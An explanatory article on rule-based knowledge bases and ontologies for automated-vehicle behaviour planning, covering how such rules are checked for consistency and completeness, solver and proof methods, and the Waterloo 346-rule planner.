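# Rule-based knowledge bases for automated driving and whether their rules can be verified

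## What a driving rule base is and what it means to verify one

An automated vehicle must decide many times a minute whether to stop, yield, follow the car ahead, overtake or carry on. Some vehicles decide using explicit rules of the form IF the vehicle meets this situation THEN take this action. A rule base is the collection of these rules, together with a method for choosing among rules that apply at the same time. Engineers keep the rules separate from the program that applies them. The idea comes from expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules, often to give medical advice. Rule bases are attractive for driving because a person can read the rules, find the one that caused a bad decision and change it.

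Software can also examine explicit rules before the car moves. Verifying a rule base means showing by analysis, without relying on test drives, that it has a stated property. The property may be simple (no two rules ever call for incompatible actions) or demanding (a car that obeys the rules never causes a certain kind of collision). A rule base can be called "verified" in either case, even though proving the first property does not prove the second.

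### Where the rules sit and how they run

Perception software turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a description of the surroundings. Planning software then works in layers. *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2024) describes a typical set from a University of Waterloo research car. A mission planner picks the sequence of lanes to the destination and converts it into intents, such as turning right at the next intersection. A behaviour planner takes the current intent and the description of the surroundings and picks a manoeuvre. A local planner finds a smooth trajectory for that manoeuvre, and a controller works out the steering, throttle and braking.

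The driving rules discussed here belong to the behaviour planner. They output manoeuvres such as "slow down and halt at the stop line", not control commands such as "turn the wheel four degrees". Any proof about them therefore assumes that the layers below can and do carry out the manoeuvre.

A decision starts with a scene, the set of facts the vehicle currently holds about itself and its surroundings, such as its speed, a stop line ahead or a pedestrian on the crossing. The rule engine checks every rule's condition against the scene, and the rules whose conditions are true "fire". If they call for different actions, conflict resolution picks one. The engine passes that action on and repeats the cycle with a new scene. *Production System (OPS-5)*, a lecture page on a rule language from the expert-system era, describes the same cycle as match, conflict resolution and act, with a halt if no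 rule matches. Halting is a nuisance in a program that advises a doctor, but a car travelling at 100 km/h keeps moving when its rule engine has no output, and what happens next depends on what the lower layers do without a command.

Car makers and universities had built driving rule bases by the mid-1990s. Niehaus and Stengel (1990), in *An expert system for automated highway driving*, built one for limited-access highways. It took in the traffic situation, signals, road signs and a strategy chosen by the driver, and issued commands to the controllers for throttle, steering and brakes. Its engine used backward chaining, which starts from a question and looks for rules and facts that would answer it, whereas forward chaining starts from the facts and applies the rules that match them. They tried the system in a traffic simulator. The Federal Highway Administration's *Knowledge Based Systems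 and Learning Methods for AHS* (1995) reviews work on automated highway systems (AHS) and describes a "cruise planner" of 140 rules written by engineers at Mazda. The planner divided the space around the car into twelve regions and labelled other vehicles' speeds with words such as "fast" and "slow". Under one rule, if the current action was a lane change and another vehicle in the back-side region was "fast", the planner switched the action to waiting. The rules took about a second to run, while simpler driving programs underneath updated every tenth of a second.

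The Federal Highway Administration report called Niehaus and Stengel's rules "clear and compelling" but found the system inflexible, because its designers had to foresee every configuration, down to "waiting for a gap in left lane". The report's researchers had built their own rule-based prototype, and they expected validation and verification to be the only fundamental problems in scaling up most of it.

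A learned policy makes the same decision with a function, usually a neural network, that developers train on driving data. The result is a large array of numbers with no separate conditions to read. Bouchard and colleagues credit deep learning with finding the structure of a problem while solving it, so people don't have to write that structure down, but they name its lack of transparency as the main drawback. In his master's thesis, *Expert System and a Rule Set Development Method for Urban Behaviour Planning*, Bouchard (2020) adds that such models lack reliable methods for assuring proper behaviour on new inputs. An analyst can at least write down the conditions under which two rules in a rule base would clash, but a network has no list of rules to go through, so the analyst has to examine the function as a whole.

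### Consistency, completeness and rules that do no work

The first program to check a rule base for logical faults was written for ONCOCIN, a system that advised Stanford physicians on chemotherapy protocols. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described it in 1982 in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*. Developers of such systems had mostly found mistakes by running test cases. Suwa and his colleagues argued that even hundreds of runs rarely guarantee a rule base free of errors. Their program inspected the rules directly and could run before the rest of the system worked. The faults they defined apply almost unchanged to driving rules.

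A rule base is consistent if, whenever several rules can apply at once, the vehicle can obey all of them. Two rules can require different actions and still be consistent, such as "stay below 80 km/h" and "stay in lane". A larger group of rules can be inconsistent even if every pair in it is consistent. Suppose the car ahead is slow, and the rules require the vehicle to hold its speed, keep thirty metres behind the car ahead, and stay in its lane. The vehicle can obey any two of these rules by changing lane, slowing down or closing in, but it cannot keep obeying all three. For this reason, *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992), a survey of the early checkers, defines inconsistency for sets of rules and not only for pairs.

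Completeness means that every situation in a stated range triggers at least one rule. A situation here is a class of scenes that call for the same decision. For a car, the natural range is its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which it is meant to drive, but nobody can list everything that may turn up there. The Federal Highway Administration report mentions a moose on the highway and a refrigerator falling off a truck. Becker (2024), in *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, a paper on checking driving requirements that engineers draw as traffic scenes, notes that ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, requires a specification to have both properties. Becker adds that completeness can be defined only relative to something else, such as an earlier hazard analysis. A rule base can therefore be complete in this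 sense and still have no rule for a moose, if the hazard analysis overlooked it.

A rule is redundant if removing it would change no decision. Usually this is because another rule subsumes it, meaning that the other rule has the same action and a broader condition. Redundancy does no harm at first, but Suwa and colleagues foresaw problems when someone later revises one of the two rules but not the other.

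Some rules can never fire because no possible scene satisfies their conditions. An example is a rule that begins "IF the vehicle is approaching the intersection AND is already inside it". To find such rules, a checker needs a list of impossible combinations of facts, which people who know the domain have to supply. A rule that can never fire deserves attention because its author presumably meant it to cover something.

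Preece and colleagues insist that all of these are anomalies, meaning symptoms of probable errors rather than certain ones. A sound rule may look redundant only because someone left a condition out of the broader rule that subsumes it. The right repair is then to restore the missing condition rather than delete the narrower rule.

### Three rules and eight situations

A toy rule base illustrates most of this. It has three rules and three yes/no conditions: a stop line ahead, a pedestrian on the crossing, and a vehicle close behind.

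- R1: IF stop line THEN stop.
- R2: IF no stop line AND pedestrian THEN stop.
- R3: IF no pedestrian AND vehicle close behind THEN keep speed.

Three yes/no conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations.

| No. | Stop line ahead | Pedestrian on crossing | Vehicle close behind | Rules that fire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | none | gap |
| 2 | no | no | yes | R3 | keep speed |
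| 3 | no | yes | no | R2 | stop |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | R2 | stop |
| 5 | yes | no | no | R1 | stop |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | R1, R3 | conflict: stop or keep speed |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | R1 | stop |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | R1 | stop |

The rule base is incomplete because no rule fires in situation 1, and inconsistent because R1 and R3 conflict in situation 6. None of the three rules is redundant. A fourth rule, "IF stop line AND pedestrian THEN stop", would be redundant because it could fire only in situations 7 and 8, where R1 already stops the car.

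The ONCOCIN checker worked in almost the same way. It grouped the rules that set the same value, such as the dose of one drug in one chemotherapy, made a table of every combination of their conditions and checked each row for problems. Suwa and colleagues' worked example also has three conditions and eight combinations. The program found one conflict, one redundancy and two missing rules there. In regular use, it found missing rules that the oncology expert had overlooked. The conflicts and redundancies mostly came from rules that someone had filed under the wrong drug or protocol.

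Later checkers used other definitions, and what a clean report shows depends on the definition. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) described CHECK, a Lockheed program that looked for conflicting, redundant and subsumed rules, circular chains, conditions that nothing could satisfy and conclusions that nothing used. According to Preece and colleagues, CHECK reported two rules as conflicting only if their conditions were logical duplicates. R1 and R3 have quite different conditions, so CHECK would find no conflict in the toy rule base and would miss the clash in situation 6. It searched for gaps only by looking for values that no rule mentions. Here it would report that no rule mentions the absence of a vehicle behind, which hints at situation 1 but does not identify it.

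Both faults are quick to repair. A default rule, which the engine tries only after all others have failed, closes the gap: IF no other rule fires THEN keep speed. ONCOCIN had such rules, and its checker did not report a default as conflicting with the ordinary rule it backed up. To resolve the conflict, the designers can rank the actions by caution and have the engine choose the more cautious one, as the Waterloo planner does with its manoeuvres. The car then stops in situation 6. Every row now has exactly one action, and a checker would pass the rule base as complete and free of unresolved conflicts.

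This hardly makes the car safer. In situation 1 it now keeps its speed whenever there is no stop line, no pedestrian on the crossing and nobody close behind, even if a stalled truck is blocking the road. If the default were "stop" instead, the car would halt on an empty motorway. Choosing "stop" as the cautious action in situation 6 can also cause a collision. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 60 km/h, ten metres apart, and the driver behind takes one second to react. That driver covers almost seventeen metres before braking, so if both vehicles then brake equally hard, they collide. Ranking "stop" above "keep speed" doesn't establish which is safer, because the danger depends on speeds and distances that the three conditions leave out.

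### Searching for a fault without listing every case

Tables quickly become impractical because each further yes/no condition doubles the number of rows. Twenty conditions give 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows. Conflicts between pairs of rules are easier to check than gaps, because *n* rules form only *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 300 rules that is 44,850 pairs, a trivial number for a computer. To rule out gaps, the checker has to establish that every combination of conditions matches at least one rule. Preece and colleagues judged that the table method becomes intractable as conditions and values multiply, and that it worked for ONCOCIN only because the rules fell into small separate groups.

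A solver turns the question round. It does not visit each situation to see whether a rule fires. It takes a description of the fault as a formula and looks for any scene that makes the formula true. Write *s* for stop line, *p* for pedestrian and *f* for a follower close behind. A gap is a scene in which all three rules fail to fire:

not *s*, and not (not *s* and *p*), and not (not *p* and *f*).

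The first part forces *s* to be false. With *s* false, the second part forces *p* to be false, and with *p* false, the third forces *f* to be false. These three deductions lead to situation 1. A conflict between R2 and R3 would require *p* to be both true and false, so the solver can rule it out immediately. Adding seventeen conditions that don't appear in these rules would lengthen the table to over a million rows but wouldn't change the deductions.

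*Knowledge-Base Reduction* (Ginsberg, 1988) describes a checker that also follows chains of rules, in which one rule's conclusion feeds another's condition. Ginsberg conceded that any method guaranteed to find every contradiction must be intractable in the worst case, but found such a method feasible for fairly complex rule bases in actual use.

Driving rules also contain numbers, so they can be checked with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which handles logic and arithmetic together. For example, one rule might brake when the distance to the car ahead is under 20 metres, and another might keep speed when it is over 15. A table that treats these as two unrelated yes/no conditions reports a gap where both are false, although no distance is both 20 metres or more and 15 or less. The ONCOCIN checker made the same kind of mistake when it proposed a missing rule for a meaningless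 combination of values. An SMT solver proves that there is no gap and returns a counterexample to consistency, such as 17 metres, where both rules fire. As Becker explains, the solver can return three answers: *sat*, with values that satisfy the constraints; *unsat*, a proof that no such values exist; and *unknown*, which does not count as a pass, when it runs out of time or its method cannot decide.

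Whether a car can obey two rules together may also depend on how cars move, and exact equations of motion are difficult for solvers to handle. Becker's method uses two approximate models instead. One allows more movement than a real car is capable of, so if there is no way to obey both rules in that model, no real car can obey them together. The other allows less movement than a real car is capable of, so a real car can drive any solution found in it.

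Model checking examines sequences of steps, searching all reachable states of a model for one that breaks a stated property, or for an endless loop in which something required never happens. The repaired toy rule base has such a loop. A car stops at the line as R1 requires. At the next decision the line is still ahead, so R1 fires again, and the car never moves on. The table can't show this loop because each row describes a single moment. A model checker would return it as a counterexample, given a model in which the car can be approaching the line, standing at it or past it. Bounded model checking, which often relies on an SMT solver, checks sequences only up to a chosen length, so finding no fault doesn't rule one out in longer sequences.

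Theorem proving derives a property from stated assumptions by steps that a computer can check, often with a person supplying the main idea. It can cover infinitely many cases at once. Let *d* be the distance to the stop line, *v* the speed, *b* the braking rate and *T* the time between decisions, and consider the rule

IF *d* ≤ *vT* + *v*²/(2*b*) THEN brake.

The car needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. Suppose it has at least that much room. If the rule does not fire, *d* exceeds *vT* + *v*²/(2*b*), so after the car covers *vT* metres at constant speed, it still has more than *v*²/(2*b*) metres left at the next decision. If the rule fires, the car has enough room to stop. So a car that starts with enough room never crosses the line, at any speed. The proof assumes that *d* is the true distance, that the speed never rises between decisions, and that the brakes can slow the car at rate *b*, which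 they may not do on ice.

### Three questions behind the word "verified"

Someone who reports that a driving rule base has passed verification may be answering any of three questions.

One question is whether the rules are internally coherent, meaning free of unresolved conflicts, gaps, redundancies and dead rules. An analyst can answer it from the rules and a list of which facts can occur together, while knowing little about roads. The checkers of the 1980s tested for this kind of coherence. The repaired toy rule base passes most of their tests, but a car following it would still drive badly.

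Another question is whether the rules guarantee a stated safety property, such as never crossing a stop line without halting. Proving this requires a precise statement of the property, a model of how the car moves, and usually assumptions about what other road users will do. The braking rule above has such a guarantee and would keep it even in a rule base full of redundant rules. Coherence alone doesn't provide one, so a coherent rule base may have no safety guarantee. A proof applies only where its assumptions hold, so they are worth checking before the theorem.

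Even verified rules can lead to the wrong action if the situation the vehicle recognises does not match the road. If perception misses the pedestrian, the toy rule base treats situation 3 as situation 1 and keeps its speed, as its default rule requires. No analysis of the rules can detect this error, because the rules work as intended on the scene they receive. Niehaus and Stengel's original expert system took its inputs as given. They soon set out to relax that assumption in *Rule-based guidance for highway driving in the presence of uncertainty*. From simulations in *Probability-Based Decision Making for Automated Highway Driving* (1991), they concluded that uncertainty about surrounding traffic "can and must be taken into account". When the Waterloo planner drove 110 kilometres on public roads, Bouchard attributed all 58 human interventions to noisy perception or the short range of the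 lidar, and none to the rules.

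## Ontologies that recognise the traffic situation

A rule such as "IF another vehicle has priority THEN give way" needs a fact that no sensor measures. Perception software may report a car 25 metres away, heading east at 8 metres per second, and the map adds the nearby lanes and intersections, but neither includes the fact that this car has priority. To infer such facts, several research groups use an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes (vehicle, lane, intersection) and of relations between their members (a vehicle *is on* a lane, a lane *leads to* an intersection). A program called a reasoner combines the ontology with the current facts and can infer that a scene belongs to a named situation, such as "approaching an intersection where another vehicle has priority". Driving rules can then refer to that situation by name.

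### How a reasoner classifies things

An ontology holds general statements about classes, while the current scene supplies statements about individuals. In *A Concept to Support AI Models by Using Ontologies*, Grabowski and Wang turned Germany's technical specifications for lane markings into an ontology. In it, every stop line is a perpendicular marking, and stop lines occur at junctions but not on motorways. If camera software identifies a white line as a stop line, a reasoner can infer that the line runs across the lane and that the car is not on a motorway.

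A class can also have a definition, which the reasoner uses to sort individuals. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines a "non-moving dynamical object" as a dynamical object with a velocity of 0.0. A parked car falls outside this definition if sensor noise gives it a speed of 0.1 metres per second. Somebody therefore has to decide which measurements count as standing still, "near" or "from the left". Westhofen and colleagues compute such facts from the raw data in a separate step before the reasoner runs.

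Most of the groups discussed here write their classes in the Web Ontology Language (OWL) and their IF–THEN rules in the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL).

### From two cars to a decision to give way

In *Core Ontologies for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Ichise and colleagues built a decision system for intersections without traffic lights and narrow two-way roads, both common in Japanese cities. Their knowledge base has 147 classes across a map ontology, a control ontology for driving actions and paths, and a car ontology for vehicles and their equipment. They entered map data for part of Nagoya, including 111 intersections, 302 one-way lanes, 6 two-way lanes and 330 traffic lights, and added a 4.4-kilometre route divided into 140 segments. This produced 36,424 short statements, such as "this lane belongs to that road segment", to which they added right-of-way regulations as SWRL rules.

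When the car detects another vehicle nearby, the software adds that vehicle's position, speed and heading to the knowledge base. The reasoner applies the rules, and a query retrieves a decision such as "Stop", "Go", "ToLeft" or "Give Way". A path planner then changes the route or stops the car.

A simplified example shows the steps. Suppose the traffic code gives priority to vehicles coming from the left, and a developer expresses this in two rules:

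- P1: IF the car is on a lane that leads to an uncontrolled intersection AND another vehicle is on a lane that leads to the same intersection AND that vehicle is coming from the left THEN that vehicle has priority.
- P2: IF another vehicle has priority THEN give way.

The car is driving north, and perception detects vehicle 17 heading east. Ordinary code matches both positions to the map, which puts the car on lane A and vehicle 17 on lane B. The code also compares the headings and finds that vehicle 17 is coming from the west, which is to the car's left. The map shows that both lanes lead to intersection X, which is uncontrolled. All of P1's conditions now hold, so the reasoner adds the fact "vehicle 17 has priority". This fact satisfies P2, which produces "give way", and the planner slows the car.

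The same two rules work at every uncontrolled intersection on the map, so their author doesn't have to foresee each layout. But P1 gives priority to vehicle 17 even if that vehicle is 300 metres away. A usable version would need a condition on distance or arrival time, and ordinary code would have to supply that fact too.

The rules for narrow roads are similar. If another vehicle is heading the opposite way in the same two-way lane, it is oncoming, and one of the two has to make room. "ToLeft" is presumably for this case, since traffic in Japan keeps left.

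Zhao and colleagues report an average of about 150 milliseconds per decision, including reasoning and retrieving the result, compared with about a second for Mazda's 140 rules. A car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in 150 milliseconds. The average does not show how long the slowest decisions took, and those matter most when the car has to brake. *Ontologies for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Ichise and colleagues, 2015) also describes a field test with a real vehicle, which covered speeding and decisions at intersections. *Ontology-Based Driving Decision Making* (Zhao, Ichise and colleagues, 2017) returns to uncontrolled intersections and still calls the work a feasibility study.

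In *Ontology-based traffic scene modeling, traffic regulations dependent situational awareness and decision-making*, Buechel, Hinz and colleagues (2017) derived their decision rules directly from traffic regulations and matched the concepts in their ontology to the regulations' terms. The ontology is modular, so developers can exchange one country's regulations for another's. The test scenarios included intersections, street railways and police officers directing traffic. An officer's signals override the traffic lights, so the system has to work out which regulation applies before it can choose an action. Zhao and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing intersections without lights.

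*A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (2023) describes another system that expresses right of way as generally as possible. Its map joins lane segments through connectors, and a relation marks the pairs of connectors that conflict, which the vehicle uses to reason about right of way. Traffic rules that don't fit this form become individual entries in a class called "TrafficRule".

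### When no vehicle has priority

Now suppose vehicle 17 comes from the right. P1 does not fire, and the car should go. The natural rule is P3: IF no vehicle has priority THEN go.

P3 is a problem because OWL and SWRL use open-world reasoning, which treats an unstated fact as unknown rather than false. At an empty intersection, the reasoner does not infer that any vehicle has priority, but it also cannot prove that none has, so P3's condition remains unknown and the car waits.

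Westhofen and colleagues see a benefit in the caution of open-world reasoning. If perception misses a road user with an unusual shape, such as someone in a carnival costume, the reasoner cannot infer that a road user is present, but it does not conclude that the road is clear.

Closed-world reasoning treats every unstated fact as false. The toy rule base with the stop line worked this way, since "no pedestrian" only meant that perception had reported none. With this reasoning, P3 lets the car cross an empty intersection, but also lets it go when perception has missed an approaching vehicle with priority.

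Developers can avoid choosing between a useless rule and a dangerous one by basing the rule on a positive fact. If the sensors have a clear view of every approach and the perception software finds no vehicle there, it can assert "all approaches visible and empty". A rule that infers "go" from this fact works under open-world reasoning. If a parked van blocks the view, the software doesn't assert the fact and the car waits. The assertion may still be wrong, for instance if the software overlooks a motorcyclist, but testers can measure how often that happens. A quicker fix is to have the surrounding program choose "go" whenever the query returns no "give way", but this reintroduces closed-world reasoning in ordinary code that the reasoner does not check.

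Many rules that call for caution can be triggered without proving that something is absent. In *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026), one rule requires a vehicle to stop whenever a pedestrian occupies an intersection relevant to its path. Detecting one such pedestrian satisfies the condition.

Prohibitions are subject to a related limit. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) points out that SWRL cannot express a rule whose conclusion is "not D", such as "do not overtake". Its rules instead take the current situation and motion as input and give the vehicle's next motion, so the developer has to state what the car should do in place of the forbidden action.

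### What a reasoner can check

A reasoner can find some of the faults that the early rule checkers looked for. If a developer defines a class "motorway stop line" in an ontology where stop lines never occur on motorways, the reasoner can prove from the definitions alone that the class has no members, so any rule that requires such a stop line can never fire. It can also detect contradictory definitions and prove that one class contains another.

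Westhofen and colleagues list further questions of this kind, such as whether a foggy night and sun glare can occur together, whether a pedestrian moving at 40 km/h fits the modelled knowledge, and whether left turns and right turns cover all the scenarios. They designed their ontology to answer such questions, but their evaluation on drone recordings of urban traffic concentrated on the narrower task of recognising which scenarios and road users belong to given classes.

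A reasoner's answers depend on what the ontology's developers wrote down. OWL allows any two classes to overlap unless a statement rules it out, so if the developers have not stated that a pedestrian cannot be a vehicle, the reasoner accepts an object that is both.

Like the toy rule base, a reasoner cannot check whether the detected facts are correct. It also cannot detect that the ontology lacks a class for something that matters on the road. Westhofen and colleagues propose finding such omissions by searching traffic data for dangerous encounters that no listed factor explains. Developers add the missing factor and repeat the search until unexplained encounters become rare. The method assumes that the number of factors is finite and that they can be recognised in data. A danger too rare to appear in the recordings would still be missing from the ontology.

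### Tracing a manoeuvre back to the law

Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, use an ontology during development, before any car drives by it. They link each required manoeuvre to its source and document the assumptions made on the way from one to the other. Their example is section 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation, under which drivers must let pedestrians cross if they foreseeably intend to use a pedestrian crossing. An administrative guideline specifies the road marking and the blue sign that identify a crossing. Four SWRL rules lead from the street to the manoeuvre:

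- IF the road marking is in the zone ahead THEN the car has captured the marking.
- IF the car has captured the marking and the blue sign AND is near the crossing THEN there is a valid crossing.
- IF there is a valid crossing AND a pedestrian is near it THEN the pedestrian intends to cross.
- IF a pedestrian intends to cross THEN keep the lane and stop.

The third rule goes beyond the wording of section 26, which requires a foreseeable intention. Salem and colleagues assumed that standing near the crossing is enough to show one.

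The four rules are consistent, and the car stops for a pedestrian at the crossing. In a second scenario, the pedestrian steps into the road between the car and the crossing. The third rule does not fire, so the car keeps its speed and hits the pedestrian. The written legal analysis treated the pedestrian as near the crossing in both scenarios and required the car to stop. But the ontology defined "near" by zone, and the second pedestrian's zone did not count as near. A consistency check cannot detect this error because the rules do not contradict each other.

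The documentation makes the error easier to locate because an auditor can trace the decision back to the missing intention, then to the assumption about position, and finally to section 26. Readable rules alone would show which condition failed, but the documented assumption also shows why the condition was there. A lawyer can challenge that assumption without reading SWRL.

Salem and colleagues removed the location requirement, citing German court decisions that in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross outside the marking. Without it, the car stops in both scenarios, but it also stops for anyone standing on the pavement near a crossing. They suggest adding the pedestrian's posture to the conditions.

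The example covers two scenarios and only legal sources, so it does not show how well the method would trace requirements to a safety analysis. Salem and colleagues do not claim that the method guarantees legal compliance. They entered the objects in each scenario by hand, and the reasoner cannot detect mistakes in that step.

### Reasoners that inform a neural network

In Zhao and colleagues' system, the reasoner's output is the driving decision. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, instead pass their reasoner's output to a vision-language model (a neural network that takes images and text), which guides a trajectory planner. Their ontology has 177 SWRL rules, 39 of which identify risks that one road user poses to another.

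Under one rule, if a vehicle brakes unexpectedly for no apparent reason, something unseen may be crossing in front of it. In a test scene with a hidden pedestrian, this rule fired and the model chose to brake hard. A comparison system that picked rules by matching keywords retrieved general rules about pedestrians, and the model chose only gentle braking. Like P3, the first rule depends on an absence, but here a missed detection leads to unnecessary braking rather than permission to go.

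Liu and colleagues tested their system on 387 scenes. It scored 90.29 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 87.53 for the best keyword or text-matching method and 86.22 without any information from the rules.

An auditor can see which risk rules fired and which facts triggered them. The final decision is harder to trace, because the network weighs those results against the camera images and may not follow them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or missed observations can change which rules fire, and that the reasoner can identify only the kinds of risk its rules cover.

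## The Waterloo rule engine: 346 rules driving a car on public roads

The rule engine that Bouchard and colleagues built at the University of Waterloo makes the driving decisions itself, and no neural network reinterprets its output. It ran in a modified Lincoln MKZ nicknamed Autonomoose, which had driven more than 100 kilometres on public roads by August 2018.

The engine has 346 rules, of which 330 choose a manoeuvre and 16 set its details. In a thesis on the same planner and drive, Bouchard counts only 75, partly because the rule format differs. A rule in the thesis can join several alternatives with OR (the longest, for overtaking, has 21), while the later paper's format has no OR, so each alternative needs its own rule.

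### Rules, manoeuvres and caution

A rule's condition is a list of constraints joined by AND. Each constraint uses =, ≤ or ≥ to compare one feature of the scene with a fixed value or another feature. Examples are "the car is approaching an intersection" and "the car's speed is at least that of the vehicle ahead". A feature that currently has no value, such as the width of the next intersection when there is none, counts as "undefined", and any ≤ or ≥ comparison with it is false. The action is one of seven manoeuvres and its parameters, for example "decelerate to a halt, at the stop line".

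| Manoeuvre, most cautious first | Manoeuvre rules | Parameter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-Stop | 111 | 0 |
| Stop | 2 | 0 |
| Yield | 23 | 2 |
| Decelerate-To-Halt | 67 | 8 |
| Pass-Obstacle | 20 | 2 |
| Follow-Leader | 54 | 3 |
| Track-Speed (drive at a target speed) | 53 | 1 |
| Total | 330 | 16 |

In many older expert systems, one rule's conclusion becomes a fact for the next rule, so the order of the rules affects the result. Bouchard didn't want the people maintaining the rules to have to reason about order. The engine therefore checks all the manoeuvre rules against the same scene, and when several fire, it keeps the most cautious manoeuvre. He ranks them this way because collisions at low speed are usually less deadly.

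The ranking makes some mistakes easier to notice than others. A cautious rule that fires when it shouldn't overrides every more permissive rule, so the car stops for no reason and anyone on board will notice. If a cautious rule is missing, a permissive rule determines what the car does, and the car keeps driving with no sign of a mistake.

An emergency stop also sounds an alarm that tells the safety driver to take over, so a third of the manoeuvre rules (111) end in a request for human help. Of these, 48 mark the limits of the ODD and 63 only check that the incoming data make sense. The 63 stop the car if, for example, the perception system reports a parked vehicle that is moving, or two different vehicles directly ahead. Bouchard and colleagues consider them removable once the car's software components work together properly, which would leave 267 manoeuvre rules. Removing them is safe only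 if the perception system never produces such a contradiction again.

### One scene through both layers

Bouchard and colleagues illustrate the engine with a small example. The car is approaching an intersection at 35 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. There is a stop line, and a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. The example has five manoeuvre rules:

- M1: always THEN Track-Speed, at the speed limit.
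- M2: IF approaching an intersection AND crosswalk occupied THEN Decelerate-To-Halt, at the end of the lane.
- M3: IF at an intersection AND crosswalk occupied THEN Decelerate-To-Halt, at the end of the lane.
- M4: IF approaching an intersection AND stop line THEN Decelerate-To-Halt, at the stop line.
- M5: IF at an intersection AND stop line THEN Decelerate-To-Halt, at the stop line.

M1, M2 and M4 fire. Decelerate-To-Halt is more cautious than Track-Speed, so the engine drops M1's proposal. It now has one manoeuvre but two stopping points, the end of the lane and the stop line. These become the input to the parameter layer, which has three rules:

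- N1: IF Track-Speed THEN drive at the target speed.
- N2: IF Decelerate-To-Halt AND end of lane proposed AND stop line undefined THEN stop at the end of the lane.
- N3: IF Decelerate-To-Halt AND stop line proposed THEN stop at the stop line.

Only N3 fires, and the local planner receives the command to decelerate to a halt at the stop line.

Without the condition "stop line undefined" in N2, N2 and N3 would both fire, and the engine would pass both stopping points on, because it combines all the parameters this layer returns. Ranking by caution rules out conflicts between manoeuvres whatever the rules contain, but keeping the parameters consistent depends on writing the conditions of the 16 parameter rules carefully. Those rules form only 120 pairs, so a solver could check them all for clashes very quickly. Bouchard and colleagues do not report doing this.

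None of these rules includes the distance to the stop line, so the car would receive the same command at 80 metres as at 8. Bouchard's list of the planner's assumptions includes the missing requirement that the zone in which the car counts as "approaching" must be long enough for it to brake from the speed limit. The braking rule in the introduction had the stopping distance in its condition, which made a proof possible, but here the same safety property depends on someone setting the zone's length correctly.

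The example also has a loop. Once the car is standing at the line, M5 keeps firing and the car never leaves, as in the toy rule base with eight situations. The full planner avoids this by keeping some facts from one decision to the next. It records when the car stopped and holds the car there for three seconds. The car may then go if it has precedence and the way is clear.

### Learning rules from 683 labelled scenes

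Nobody wrote all 330 manoeuvre rules by hand. An expert supplied 683 scenes, each labelled with the correct behaviour, and an algorithm built rules to match them. This differs from extracting rules from a trained neural network, because every label comes from a person. The algorithm treats the manoeuvre layer first and then the parameter layer, in the same way:

1. Run the current rules on every labelled scene and pick at random one that they get wrong. If there is none, finish.
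2. If no rule proposes the correct behaviour for that scene, add the most general rule that does, "always THEN this behaviour", and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise a more cautious rule is overriding the correct one. Pick one of the overriding rules at random and add a single constraint to its condition, taken from the scenes in which it currently decides the outcome.
4. If the narrowed rule no longer fires in any labelled scene, discard it and never try it again. Otherwise, put it in place of the old rule. Return to step 1.

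Suppose there are only two labelled scenes. Scene A has a stop line ahead and is labelled Decelerate-To-Halt. Scene B has no stop line and is labelled Track-Speed. The algorithm starts with no rules and picks scene A, so it adds "always THEN Decelerate-To-Halt". Scene B is still wrong, so it adds "always THEN Track-Speed". The first rule is more cautious and overrides the new one, so the algorithm narrows the first rule to "IF stop line THEN Decelerate-To-Halt". Both scenes now get the correct label, and the algorithm finishes with two rules.

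The algorithm always finishes, except in one unusual case. The constraints come from a finite set of scenes, so there are only finitely many rules to try, and the algorithm never returns to a discarded one. A matching set of rules always exists because each scene is unique and has a single label, so in the worst case the algorithm could write one rule per scene. If an engineer supplies a starting rule that gives a wrong answer but already contains every constraint available from the scenes, the algorithm reports an error and the engineer has to remove that rule. In theory, the number of attempts can grow exponentially, but Bouchard and colleagues did not have this problem with 683 scenes.

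When the algorithm finishes, the rules agree with every labelled scene, but this doesn't guarantee that they are correct for any other scene. In the two-scene example, a pedestrian on a crosswalk with no stop line leads to Track-Speed, because neither label indicated that pedestrians matter. Since the algorithm chooses scenes and rules at random, two runs on the same 683 scenes could produce rule bases that agree on all of them but differ on other scenes.

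A neural network that fits its training data perfectly has the same limitation. With rules, however, a reader can see at once that these two include nothing about pedestrians, and a solver could search the full set for any scene in which Track-Speed applies while a crosswalk is occupied. Bouchard instead tested the rules on labelled scenes, in simulation, on a closed track and finally on public roads, and he acknowledges that such results cannot guarantee the rules' quality.

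### What a default rule does to completeness

M1 in the worked scene has no condition, so it makes the rule base complete, as the default does in the toy rule base. It also carries the same danger, because the car drives at the speed limit in any scene that matches no other rule. The learning algorithm can leave a rule without a condition, as it did in the two-scene example, where it never had to narrow "always THEN Track-Speed" because every other manoeuvre overrides Track-Speed.

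The planner in Bouchard's thesis has the opposite default. If no rule fires, the engine triggers an emergency stop. The expert therefore only has to write rules for the conditions in which the car may proceed, not list every danger. Bouchard recommends this pessimistic style for intersections, where the risk of collision is high.

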